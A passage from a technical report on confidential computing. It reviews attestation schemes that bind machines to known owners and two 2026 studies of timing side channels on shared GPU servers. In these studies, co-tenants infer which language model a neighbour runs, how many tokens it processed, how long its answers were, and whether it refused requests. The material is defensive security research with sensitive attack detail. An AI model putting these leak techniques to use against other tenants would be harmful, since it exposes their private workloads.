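*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's version as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The Ritual employee, whose essay predates Intel's release of the tools, saw this as the way for small hosts to vouch for their machines on equal terms with the largest clouds. The signature doesn't show whether the named owner is trustworthy, so the client still has to decide that.

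Sakurai's TEE Anchor does much the same for chips from several manufacturers and adds about five milliseconds to a check. It has not run on real Arm hardware, which was not yet on the market. Data Center Execution Assurance, from *Proof of Cloud* (2025), takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds to get a signed report from its security chip. It also makes the client depend on that chip, and researchers have broken such chips without physical access.

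These schemes should also defeat the borrowed GPU report. If the client accepts only a listed processor, then the approved software is really running inside the virtual machine, and that software checks the GPU itself.

All of these checks fail if the attacker can reach a listed machine. An insider who extracted a key from chip 8841 would pass every check until the company withdrew the chip's certificate. Someone could also steal the key before the company bought the server, so Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's Intel identity when it arrives. Apple's service on Google Cloud goes further by keeping a ledger of every machine and requiring at least two independent roots of trust for sensitive components.

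Blockchain networks reacted fastest because they had let strangers' machines join with only an attestation report. Secret Network limited membership to a list of known machines and temporarily stopped accepting new ones. According to the essay, every network that responded publicly either already screened its operators or started to.

### Timing channels on shared GPU servers

Two studies from late 2026 describe other attacks, which need neither a device in the server nor control of its operating system. In both, an ordinary customer learns about a neighbour's language model by timing the customer's own programs. Neither study demonstrated its attack in confidential mode.

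*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied Nvidia's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. Nvidia lets operators divide the GPU into isolated partitions for different customers. The hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of CPU memory, and the driver moves frequently read regions into GPU memory. All partitions share the counters and the driver, so activity in one partition changes whether and how quickly an attacker's data in another partition moves.

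The researchers used these delays to identify which language model a neighbour was running, with about 90% accuracy. A classifier trained on one cloud provider's machine and tested on another's was right 72% of the time across 20 models. The researchers also estimated how many tokens Gemma 3, a Google model with a billion weights, had processed. Their estimates were off by 4.6 tokens on average, in a test of only 20 prompts run one at a time. Nvidia replied that the leak was coarse and that it did not consider the leak a security issue.

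The customers in these tests were containers that shared one driver. In confidential mode each virtual machine has its own driver, so the delays caused by a shared driver may not occur. The shared counters are in the hardware, and their behaviour in that mode has not been tested.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, found a leak between customers on separate GPUs in one server. The attacker repeatedly times reads of its own data in the server's main memory. When another customer's GPU writes to the same memory, the reads slow down, and the length of the slowdown shows how long that customer's model was generating its answer.

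When the researchers controlled the length of the answers, their length estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model stopped on its own. The attack completed in six of nine attempts across three larger models. It could also reveal that a model had refused a request, because refusals are often short. On one model with half a billion weights, the attacker distinguished refusals from answers with 95.5% balanced accuracy. This did not work on Mistral-7B because it answered forbidden requests at full length.

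The attack requires a model that keeps moving data to main memory, usually because the model does not fit on the GPU. A typical production set-up, vLLM with a tool that stores attention data in main memory, gave no usable signal. Placing customers on separate memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to main memory, cut the slowdown from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds.

Song and colleagues' attack worked across processes, containers and user accounts, but they did not test it on confidential virtual machines. Confidential mode disables performance counters, but that would not stop the attack, which does not use them. Bounce buffers might stop it, because copies that passed through them on an ordinary machine produced no signal, and Nvidia's confidential GPUs still used them in early 2026. Newer hardware that lets the GPU write directly to private memory would remove that accidental protection.
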